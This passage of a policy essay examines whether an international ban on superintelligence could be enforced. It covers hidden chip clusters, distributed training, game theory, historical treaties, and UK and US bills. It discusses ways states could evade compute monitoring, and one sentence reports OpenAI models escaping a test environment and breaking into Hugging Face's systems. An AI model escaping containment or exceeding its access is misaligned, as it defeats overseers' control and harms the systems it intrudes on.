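One particularly useful check is for inspectors to review the code of every training run on declared chips. If they find an unpublished method, they have evidence that someone broke the rules. A team that discovers a better training method on a small hidden cluster may want to use it on a large one, and most large clusters would be monitored. The check therefore makes an illegal discovery much less useful to anyone without a large unmonitored cluster. It does not stop a state that both discovers a method and trains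 with it in secret.

Scher informally estimates that a treaty would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because most companies would obey the law and investors would leave. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it depends on how credible enforcement is. A single state could account for a large share of the remaining effort. A secret program with 500 skilled people would be a tenth the size of the leading AI companies' technical staff.

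It is also unclear how much a fall in effort would slow progress, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research. If progress is proportional to effort, a tenth of the researchers would take ten years to achieve what all of them now achieve in one. But the slowdown could be smaller, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and a smaller group might concentrate on the most promising ideas. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, a tenth of the researchers would still progress at almost a third of the current speed. The table shows how many years would pass before the hidden site in the example could reach the dangerous capability in 100 days.

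| Research effort that continues | Years if progress is proportional to effort | Years if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 10% | 19 to 31 | 6 to 10 |
| 1% | 190 to 310 | 19 to 31 |

In each range, the shorter time assumes that methods would have improved sixfold a year without the treaty, and the longer time assumes threefold. No trend in computing is likely to hold for centuries, so the largest numbers are not forecasts. But a research ban clearly affects how long chip controls last more than the exact ceiling does. Lowering the ceiling from 10^27 to 10^24 lets inspectors intervene earlier in projects they can detect. A research ban delays hidden projects by slowing the improvement of methods.

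The risk that governments would abuse their new powers varies by mechanism, from low for whistleblower rewards to high for constant monitoring of researchers' computers.

### Training spread over many sites

The example puts all 10,000 chips in one place. Developers normally do this because chips that train a model together have to exchange updates constantly, which takes very fast connections. Low-bandwidth methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then send the other sites a compressed summary of the changes. As these methods become more efficient, a violator has less reason to build one large data center.

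A state could then split its chips among 100 container-sized sites that draw about 0.1 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above that size, so another hundred would not stand out.

But spreading the chips out doesn't reduce the number the state needs, so a registry showing 10,000 missing chips would be just as informative. The state would also need more buildings, technicians and network connections, any of which could reveal the project. If each of the 100 sites had an independent 2% chance of exposure during the project, there would be an 87% chance that someone discovered at least one. The others might stay hidden if investigators couldn't trace the links between them.

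Consumer hardware would be harder to control. The proposals to track chips mostly cover specialized AI chips, but better low-bandwidth methods could let people train models on the graphics cards that millions of gamers own. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that measures to prevent superintelligence would have to be much more onerous, and would fail sooner, if powerful AI could be trained on such hardware.

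### When AI does the research

Scher's estimate of 1 to 10% assumes that most researchers would stop because they feared prison or lost their funding. Neither would stop an AI system that can do research. Anyone with its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run as many copies as their chips allowed. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI can do most of the work. Such a project would employ fewer people, so whistleblower programs, which Scher considers one of the best methods, would have fewer potential informants.

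Anthropic, a leading AI company, calculates that its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and takes some part in over 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz relates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

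The evidence for that explanation is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR did confidently rule out growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but cautioned that the speedup might be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

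The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar and may be the same improvement arriving a year later. If so, it was a one-time gain and need not lead to further acceleration. Which explanation is right matters a lot for a treaty, because a hidden project would benefit far more from AI that can keep finding new methods than from one known method it could copy.

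A hidden project with 10,000 chips might not make much progress, even if it had AIs that were capable researchers. It would have to divide the chips between running those AIs, testing their ideas and training new models, while a leading company has far more chips for each. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, so the handicap could be severe or mild.

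AIs that do research would be easier to police than human researchers if they ran on declared chips. Software could examine everything they are asked to do, and monitoring an AI this closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. A treaty could also allow chips to run only models on an approved list. To keep new models from becoming good at research, Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of their training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research ability. But evaluators cannot reliably determine the limits of a model's abilities, and none of these rules would constrain a hidden site that already has a capable model.

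Stopping such models from spreading may be harder than tracking chips, because thieves can copy weights and Scher doubts that companies could protect them from a well-resourced state. The United States and China might not have to steal them, since each could demand a model from its own companies.

### Decades or a few years?

According to MIRI's draft, a halt might have to last for decades. That would be possible only if research fell to a small fraction of its present level and stayed there. A treaty could conceivably achieve this. Progress has been fast partly because large companies spend billions of dollars on research, publish or leak many of their results, and learn from one another. A treaty would remove most of the money and drive the remaining researchers into small groups that couldn't safely share results. Academics and companies acting without government help would probably remain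 far from superintelligence for a long time, even if some broke the law.

A state that had hidden chips before the treaty took effect could protect its researchers from prosecution, give them thousands of chips and supply them with AI models that already do part of the work. The fall in research elsewhere would slow this project much less than one without this support, because it would rely on its own staff and models for new ideas. It would also need to succeed only once. I have some confidence that control of computing power would hold back such a state for several years, but I would expect it to do so for decades only if research proves much harder without the scale and openness of today's industry.

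The date a treaty takes effect therefore matters a great deal. MIRI wanted to stop development before AI could automate its own research, and the forecasters it cited in 2025 gave median dates for that automation between 2028 and 2033. Each year of delay before then leaves a future violator with more chips, better published methods and more capable models.

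## Would states keep a ban that others could break?

A state with 10,000 hidden chips would also have to want a superintelligence. Whether it does depends on what its leaders think would happen if they built one, and on what they expect their rivals to do.

### Two games

People often describe the race to build advanced AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess and get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. Similarly, two states might each prefer that both hold back, yet each do better by building advanced AI, whether or not the other does.

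The stag hunt gives more reason for hope. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to stay if he expects the other to stay, and to go after a hare if he expects the other to leave. Cooperation can therefore last, but so can hunting hares separately, and which one happens depends heavily on what the hunters expect of each other.

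Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued in March 2026 that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt. In his example, a state puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival rushes, building first lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and puts the state in charge if people survive. But if the rival holds back, building raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

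Whether winning is worth those 40 points depends on the state's values, which Carlsmith doesn't specify. Suppose that a surviving world led by the state itself is worth 100 to it, one led by its rival 40, a shared one 70, and extinction 0. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The state can then expect the following:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 63 | 16 |
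| State builds | 50 | 33 |

With these values the game is a stag hunt, and the state should hold back if it is more than about 57% confident that its rival will too. If the state valued a shared world at only 50, holding back together would be worth 45, less than the 50 it could get by building alone. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, even though the risks of extinction would be the same.

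A treaty has to do more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, inspectors only have to make each side confident enough that the other is complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival is complying still wants to cheat, so someone also has to threaten to punish it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a state that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too.

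### If every builder loses

Now suppose that the strict impossibility claim is true and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone. The chance of extinction is then 100% whoever builds it. If both states hold back, the outcome is worth 70, since nobody builds a superintelligence later either. The other three outcomes are worth nothing. The state's choice makes no difference if the rival builds, so it should hold back if there is any chance that the rival will too. Even if every builder had a 1% chance of success, the state would need less than a 0.5% chance that its rival will hold back to justify doing the same, compared with 57% before.

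A ban therefore needs enforcing against the governments and companies that don't believe the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, that a country that understood the threat would want to join a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for its own people. Even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them. They suspect that people who expect some nation to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that such a leader might be reckless enough to try.

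On the scale used above, building alone is worth 95 to that leader, and holding back is worth at most 70. A leader who also expected to win the race four times out of five would value the race at about 84, and so would not want a treaty even if everyone else were certain to obey it. Carlsmith notes that this is worse than either game, because an actor who dismisses the danger may rush ahead and prefer that everyone race.

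The reasoning about believers is sound, but North Korea is a poor example. Its leaders built the bomb and then refrained from using it, whereas a ban on superintelligence has to stop people from building it. Leaders have also seen footage of what nuclear weapons do, but they still have only arguments that superintelligence would kill everyone, and those are easier to doubt.

Believing the conditional claim may also not restrain a government forever. Suppose one government's scientists report, fifteen years into a ban, that they have found a technique that works. The government could then build superintelligence without rejecting the claim, even though its scientists might be wrong.

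A government that believes superintelligence is uncontrollable could also break a treaty without trying to build one. Developers have often exceeded MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP without disaster. A government might exceed it to get better cyberweapons, planning to stop well short of the danger. Fear of superintelligence would deter it only to the extent that it was unsure where the danger begins, so the usual incentives to cheat remain for violations like this.

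Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a leader who doubted the danger probably wouldn't try to build superintelligence if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom made clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. They accept that enforcing the ban may require military force. I find this deterrent plausible for a small state whose project the coalition can find, but it is of little use if the skeptic governs the United States or China.

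### Why a few skeptics matter

The more actors who could build a superintelligence, the more likely it is that one will misjudge the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is true even if everyone wants what is best for all. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

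In the paper's model, each of N actors estimates the value of some action, and the estimates contain random errors. If the action is in fact harmful, each actor has some probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. The actor with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, so this can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased.

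If ten actors could build a superintelligence and each has an independent 5% chance per year of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 40% within one year (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% within two.

| Yearly chance that each actor goes ahead | 2 capable actors | 10 capable actors | 50 capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

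Persuading leaders that superintelligence is uncontrollable moves the world down the table, and controlling chips moves it to the left. Better training methods move it to the right by letting more actors reach the dangerous level. The yearly chance that a ban fails would be lower than these figures if others could stop some of the actors that go ahead before they succeed.

The calculation assumes that the actors decide independently, which is doubtful. Governments read much of the same evidence and watch each other. If they all became confident at the same time, the chance that anyone went ahead in a given year would be only 5%, however many there were. But one government's decision can also prompt another's. Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind because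 he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by telling colleagues he set off Britain's project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position become more reluctant to act alone. If only one government is confident that it could control a superintelligence, it should treat the others' doubts as evidence against its view. In one version of the model, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate of the net benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. This is good advice, but a government that trusts its own scientists over everyone else's is unlikely to follow it.

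The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even the paper concedes that the historical record does not clearly support its principle. The objection is reasonable for ordinary initiatives, many of which turned out well although most people opposed them. It carries less weight for an action that could kill everyone, because no historical record could include a case in which everyone died.

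The unilateralist's curse can lead states to obstruct a ban as well as break one. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when every signatory must ratify a treaty, one mistaken refusal can block it. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft carry the same risk.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Even two governments that both want a ban may be unable to agree on inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in 2020 why arms control is so rare when it would save both sides money. They found that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security, and that often no arrangement does both. They trace the problem through Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

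AI has the same difficulty. An inspector who reads a company's code to check that a training run is legal also learns how the company trains its models. A register of data centers would help a treaty body but also help an enemy choose targets. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump gave a similar reason in September 2026 for keeping American AI closed to China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

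Carlsmith expects the greatest trouble when an international body has to approve new systems as safe. The developer would have to explain its methods to a staff that might include people working for a rival government, and any leak could speed up a secret project. A full halt would require less disclosure, because inspectors who only confirm that chips are switched off don't need to see any code. The stricter treaty may therefore be easier for rivals to verify.

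### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that deterrence could partly substitute for a treaty. If a state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals could disable its project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by attacking its data centers. No state would try, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

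This is attractive when nobody can enforce a ban by agreement, because states don't have to sign anything and even a government that dismisses the danger of superintelligence has a reason to hold back. Carlsmith grants that it could emerge fairly naturally from existing rivalries, but thinks it looks dangerously unstable because it depends on states being unable to defend themselves against sabotage.

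A state that fears sabotage will harden its data centers, spread them out or move them underground. Its rivals may then want to strike before the defenses are ready. But they can't threaten a site they haven't found, and there is no agreed test for how close a project is to superintelligence. They therefore risk starting a war between nuclear powers over a harmless project, or attacking too late to stop a dangerous one.

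Carlsmith mentions that states could make the threat more reliable by building approved data centers where other states could destroy them if the agreement broke down. That could reassure both sides about the facilities they know of, but not about the hidden site in the earlier examples.

### What three imperfect prohibitions achieved

Governments have banned other technologies without being able to catch every violator. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no verification system. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments while it secretly expanded a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments began to learn the program's real size from defectors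 in 1989, and Russia's president admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

This weakens the case for expecting a large secret project to leak quickly. But most members seem to have kept to the convention, perhaps partly because germs are hard to use on a battlefield.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has inspectors. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea made their first weapons after the treaty took effect. Of the four, only North Korea had joined the treaty by the time it began building weapons. South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

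The norm against editing human embryos for birth is looser. No worldwide treaty forbids it, but many countries do. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, Russia's health ministry said such editing would be premature. He Jiankui's violation seems, if anything, to have strengthened the norm.

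All three prohibitions count as at least partial successes because the harm depends on how many people break them and how far they go. Nine nuclear powers are less dangerous than 25 would be, and He Jiankui's experiment did not affect the rest of humanity. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, a single successful violation could cause all the harm the ban was meant to prevent. A ban that was broken as often as these three would therefore only delay superintelligence.

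The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how long a ban might last. Four new nuclear powers in 56 years is about one every 14 years. If superintelligence projects succeeded at that rate, a ban would have about an even chance of lasting ten years before the first success. This comparison is probably too optimistic about the ban, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falls little from year to year, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability has been falling several-fold a year. It is too pessimistic in another respect, because nuclear weapons offered those four states protection, while a state convinced by the uncontrollability argument would expect superintelligence to bring only its own destruction.

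Yudkowsky and Soares find the nuclear age more reassuring. They point to eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war and suggest that delaying superintelligence by eighty years might well be enough. But most of that restraint came from states that already had nuclear weapons. The record of keeping other states from building them is less encouraging, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States did.

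### Does an unverifiable ban restrain only the honest?

Opponents of a ban object more directly that if nobody can check compliance, only scrupulous developers will stop, making it more likely that the wrong people build superintelligence first. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, made this argument about China in September 2026: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Carlsmith, who supports restraint, thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to acknowledge the risk of handing a permanent advantage to an authoritarian state.

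We can use Carlsmith's figures to work out how much weight the objection deserves. Suppose that without a ban the more careful state would certainly build first, at a 50% risk of extinction. If a ban fails, the state's rival builds first, at a 60% risk, and if the ban holds, the risk is 10%. If the state cares only about survival, the ban is worth adopting when its chance of holding is above 20%. But if the state also cares who is in charge afterward, and values the outcomes as in the first table, the ban needs about a 72% chance of holding. An opponent of the ban who is confident of winning and dreads the rival's victory can therefore take extinction seriously and still reject a ban that would probably work.

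A state less sure of being first should be easier to persuade to keep the ban. If it had only an even chance of being first, a 36% chance that the ban would hold would be enough. Under the strict impossibility claim, the objection no longer applies, because care makes no difference. A state that kept the ban would lose only the benefits of less powerful AI and any military lead they brought.

A ban that only honest developers obey can still delay superintelligence if those developers are well ahead, particularly since followers learn from their models and published methods. *America First*, a Substack essay, points out that the usual demand for global coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake the United States, and it asks whether the United States could slow down alone. If China could not overtake it, the United States would give up much less by stopping. Whether it could slow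 down alone depends on how quickly its lead would shrink and on whether its government would want to test this.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for "pacing," which means limiting how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that Trump told reporters "whoever wins AI, wins," and that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering." ABP Live's *'AI Could Kill Us...'* reports that Trump, when asked, said he had no concerns about AI itself, only that it would be bad not to win.

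Trump sounded like a leader who prefers the race to a treaty. CBS News reported that he put the American lead at a year or more and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes." China's reasons are different. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies and policymakers think a runaway acceleration of AI is still a long way off, so they see little reason to slow down now, especially while they are behind.

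At a summit in Washington in late September, the two governments nevertheless set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue's official name refers to "Super Intelligence," but that is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and neither government was negotiating about systems far beyond human ability.

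Their public positions shifted again in November. Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that some may read this as the journal's own view and notes that the warning does not call for slowing down. On November 19, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation," as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He met Xi Jinping later that day. Back in Washington on November 20, he said that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported these remarks and noted that he gave no details.

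The meeting's only specific commitment, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for the two countries to work together to ensure AI always stays under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). That goal assumes people can control whatever they build, which is false if the uncontrollability argument is right.

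## What do public campaigns for prohibition achieve without enforcement?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is negotiating a ban on superintelligence, so supporters of a ban are trying to create the political will. They have gathered signatures, drafted laws and lobbied legislators, mostly in Britain and the United States. Their campaigns cannot stop a laboratory in another country, but they might still delay superintelligence or make a treaty more likely.

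### From an open letter to two bills

The best-known early campaign asked for a pause rather than a ban. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter signed by more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders, including Elon Musk. They asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

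Two heads of AI laboratories have since made statements consistent with a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

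The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift it only once scientists had reached a broad consensus that people could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported building it. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

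Scientists might one day reach that consensus if the conditional claim is true, but if the strict impossibility claim is true, they could reach it only by mistake, and the prohibition should never end. The demand for public buy-in has little to do with either claim, since people could also refuse a perfectly safe superintelligence. The statement leaves open who would impose the prohibition and how they would enforce it, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign.

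ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, has tried to fill in those details by working with legislators. California Insider reported that more than 100 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI by December 2025, and Sobel, a Labour MP, put the number at over 125 in July 2026. On September 8 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

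The group's published text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk. It would also regulate what it calls precursors:

- resources, above all computing power, whose main suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much, and for what purpose;
- skills that an AI can exercise without meaningful human direction, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons;
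- "accelerants," of which the draft names one, the automation of AI research.

A person who developed superintelligence or worked on automating AI research could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defense.

The draft does not apply to work done wholly abroad. Miotti concedes that only international agreements, not a national law, can stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. The draft would therefore require the home secretary to seek a treaty and to help convene an international meeting of ministers twice a year.

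More than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Fewer lawmakers signed the letter than had backed the call for binding rules, perhaps because it asked for more or because its organizers had only a few days to collect signatures. The bill's second reading, normally the first debate on its principles, was due on November 13. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one was unlikely to go much further without government backing.

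In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it three weeks later. ControlAI advised on this bill too, but unlike ControlAI's own American draft, the bill would also pause advanced AI in general. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that took 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

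| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | UK bill (ControlAI's draft) | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence and automated AI research in the UK | Superintelligence; for a time, also training from 10^25 FLOP |
| For how long | At least six months | Until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | No end date | No end date for the ban; the pause ends once rules exist |
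| Maximum penalty for a person | None | None | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Result so far | No leading laboratory paused | Binds nobody | No government support | In committee |

The American bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers on November 3. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the bill, called for her party to make the pause and the ban its top priority (Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He told the United Nations in September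 that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

### What the polls measure

In October 2026, 64% of Americans surveyed by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research said that AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random from American households, so the figure probably measures opinion about speed fairly well. It doesn't measure support for a ban, because someone can want AI to advance more slowly and still welcome superintelligence in 2050.

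People also have many reasons for wanting AI to slow down. In another recent AP-NORC poll, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times. Voters turned against data centers in November partly because of electricity bills and noise, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Cheaper power and quieter cooling fans might satisfy some of these voters, but would do nothing about superintelligence.

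Surveys that ask about a prohibition have also found majorities, though campaign groups paid for them. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% favored outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% combines two groups that disagree about Sanders's bill, because people who would allow superintelligence once it was proven safe do not want a permanent ban.

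People can tell a pollster that something should be illegal without giving anything up. When Ansari made her appeal, a user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Pollsters could test support for a ban more rigorously by asking whether people would still want it if it delayed new medicines, or if another country might secretly continue the research.

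### A norm against building it

Laws can influence people who run little risk of punishment. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that laws make statements as well as controlling behavior directly, and that these statements can change social norms. Laws against littering, for example, can work with very little enforcement if they help make littering shameful. But Sunstein thought that anyone who supports a law for what it expresses should have plausible grounds to think it will improve social norms.

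AI researchers could respond to a norm of this kind. Most of them want to publish, to work with people they respect, and to feel that their work does some good. A few already publicly support a ban. The Los Angeles Times quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders bill. But they may have held these views before any campaign reached them, and both were still working at those companies when they spoke.

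The condemnation of He Jiankui, who edited human embryos, is evidence that a norm can survive without a worldwide law. The condemnation came from journals, universities and colleagues who found out what he had done. People working on a secret government project would not hear such disapproval, and their government would probably tell them they were serving their country.

Several companies still say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, which they would be embarrassed to do if a norm against it were taking hold. Trump's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" in government documents makes the word harder to stigmatize. The 2023 letter also counts against this theory, because more than a thousand prominent signatures did not persuade any leading laboratory to stop for six months.

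### Money and staff

The American bill would forbid people to build, own or fund a superintelligence, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. The government could dissolve a company that broke the law and confiscate its assets. Even employees who made no decisions could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years.

American export rules on encryption give some reason to think that a law can restrain large companies even if others evade it. For much of the 1990s, it was illegal to export strong encryption without a license. The free program PGP spread around the world anyway, but Netscape gave foreign users of its web browser a version with weaker encryption. Frontier AI currently comes from large companies, which have shareholders and legal departments and are easier to deter than individual programmers.

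A bill that has not passed deters investors much less than an enacted law would. If investors see a 5% chance that a future law will wipe out their stake, the stake loses about 5% of its expected value. That loss is unlikely to put off anyone who hopes to multiply their money.

The evidence about staff is mostly anecdotal. Miotti recounts that Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that those working on superintelligence think it might kill everyone before 2030. The letter to Burnham followed three days later. His resignation seems to have helped the campaign, but there is no sign that the campaign led him to resign.

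A national ban would achieve little if money and researchers moved to another country. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could avoid prosecution under ControlAI's draft by moving the affected projects to California. A ban could also lead worried employees to leave. If others replaced them, the laboratory would continue its work with fewer people inclined to object.

### Being ready for a moment of alarm

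The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that new policies often pass when an event briefly makes change possible and somebody has a proposal ready. This may be the best argument for campaigning for a ban that no government will adopt today.

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested what such campaigns achieve. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). In a January debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the House of Lords had already asked the government to recognize the threat of extinction, prevent superintelligence on British soil and champion an international prohibition. By mid-September, bills to ban superintelligence were before Parliament or on their way to Congress.

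Governments, however, mostly chose milder responses. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control. The British government refused to back Sobel's bill and rejected a "kill switch," a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency. So having a text ready helped legislators act quickly but did not persuade governments to adopt it. A worse accident might persuade them, but if it were the one the campaigners are trying to prevent, a ban would come too late.

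Some provisions would be useful in such a moment even before anyone had agreed to a treaty. ControlAI's draft requires the British government to plan for the possibility that somebody abroad develops superintelligence, and to rehearse the plan every six months. It also includes a register of who uses computing power, which Parliament could adopt without the ban. The register could matter more than the plan, because records from before a treaty would make it easier to notice chips that somebody had set aside.

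### What leaders believe

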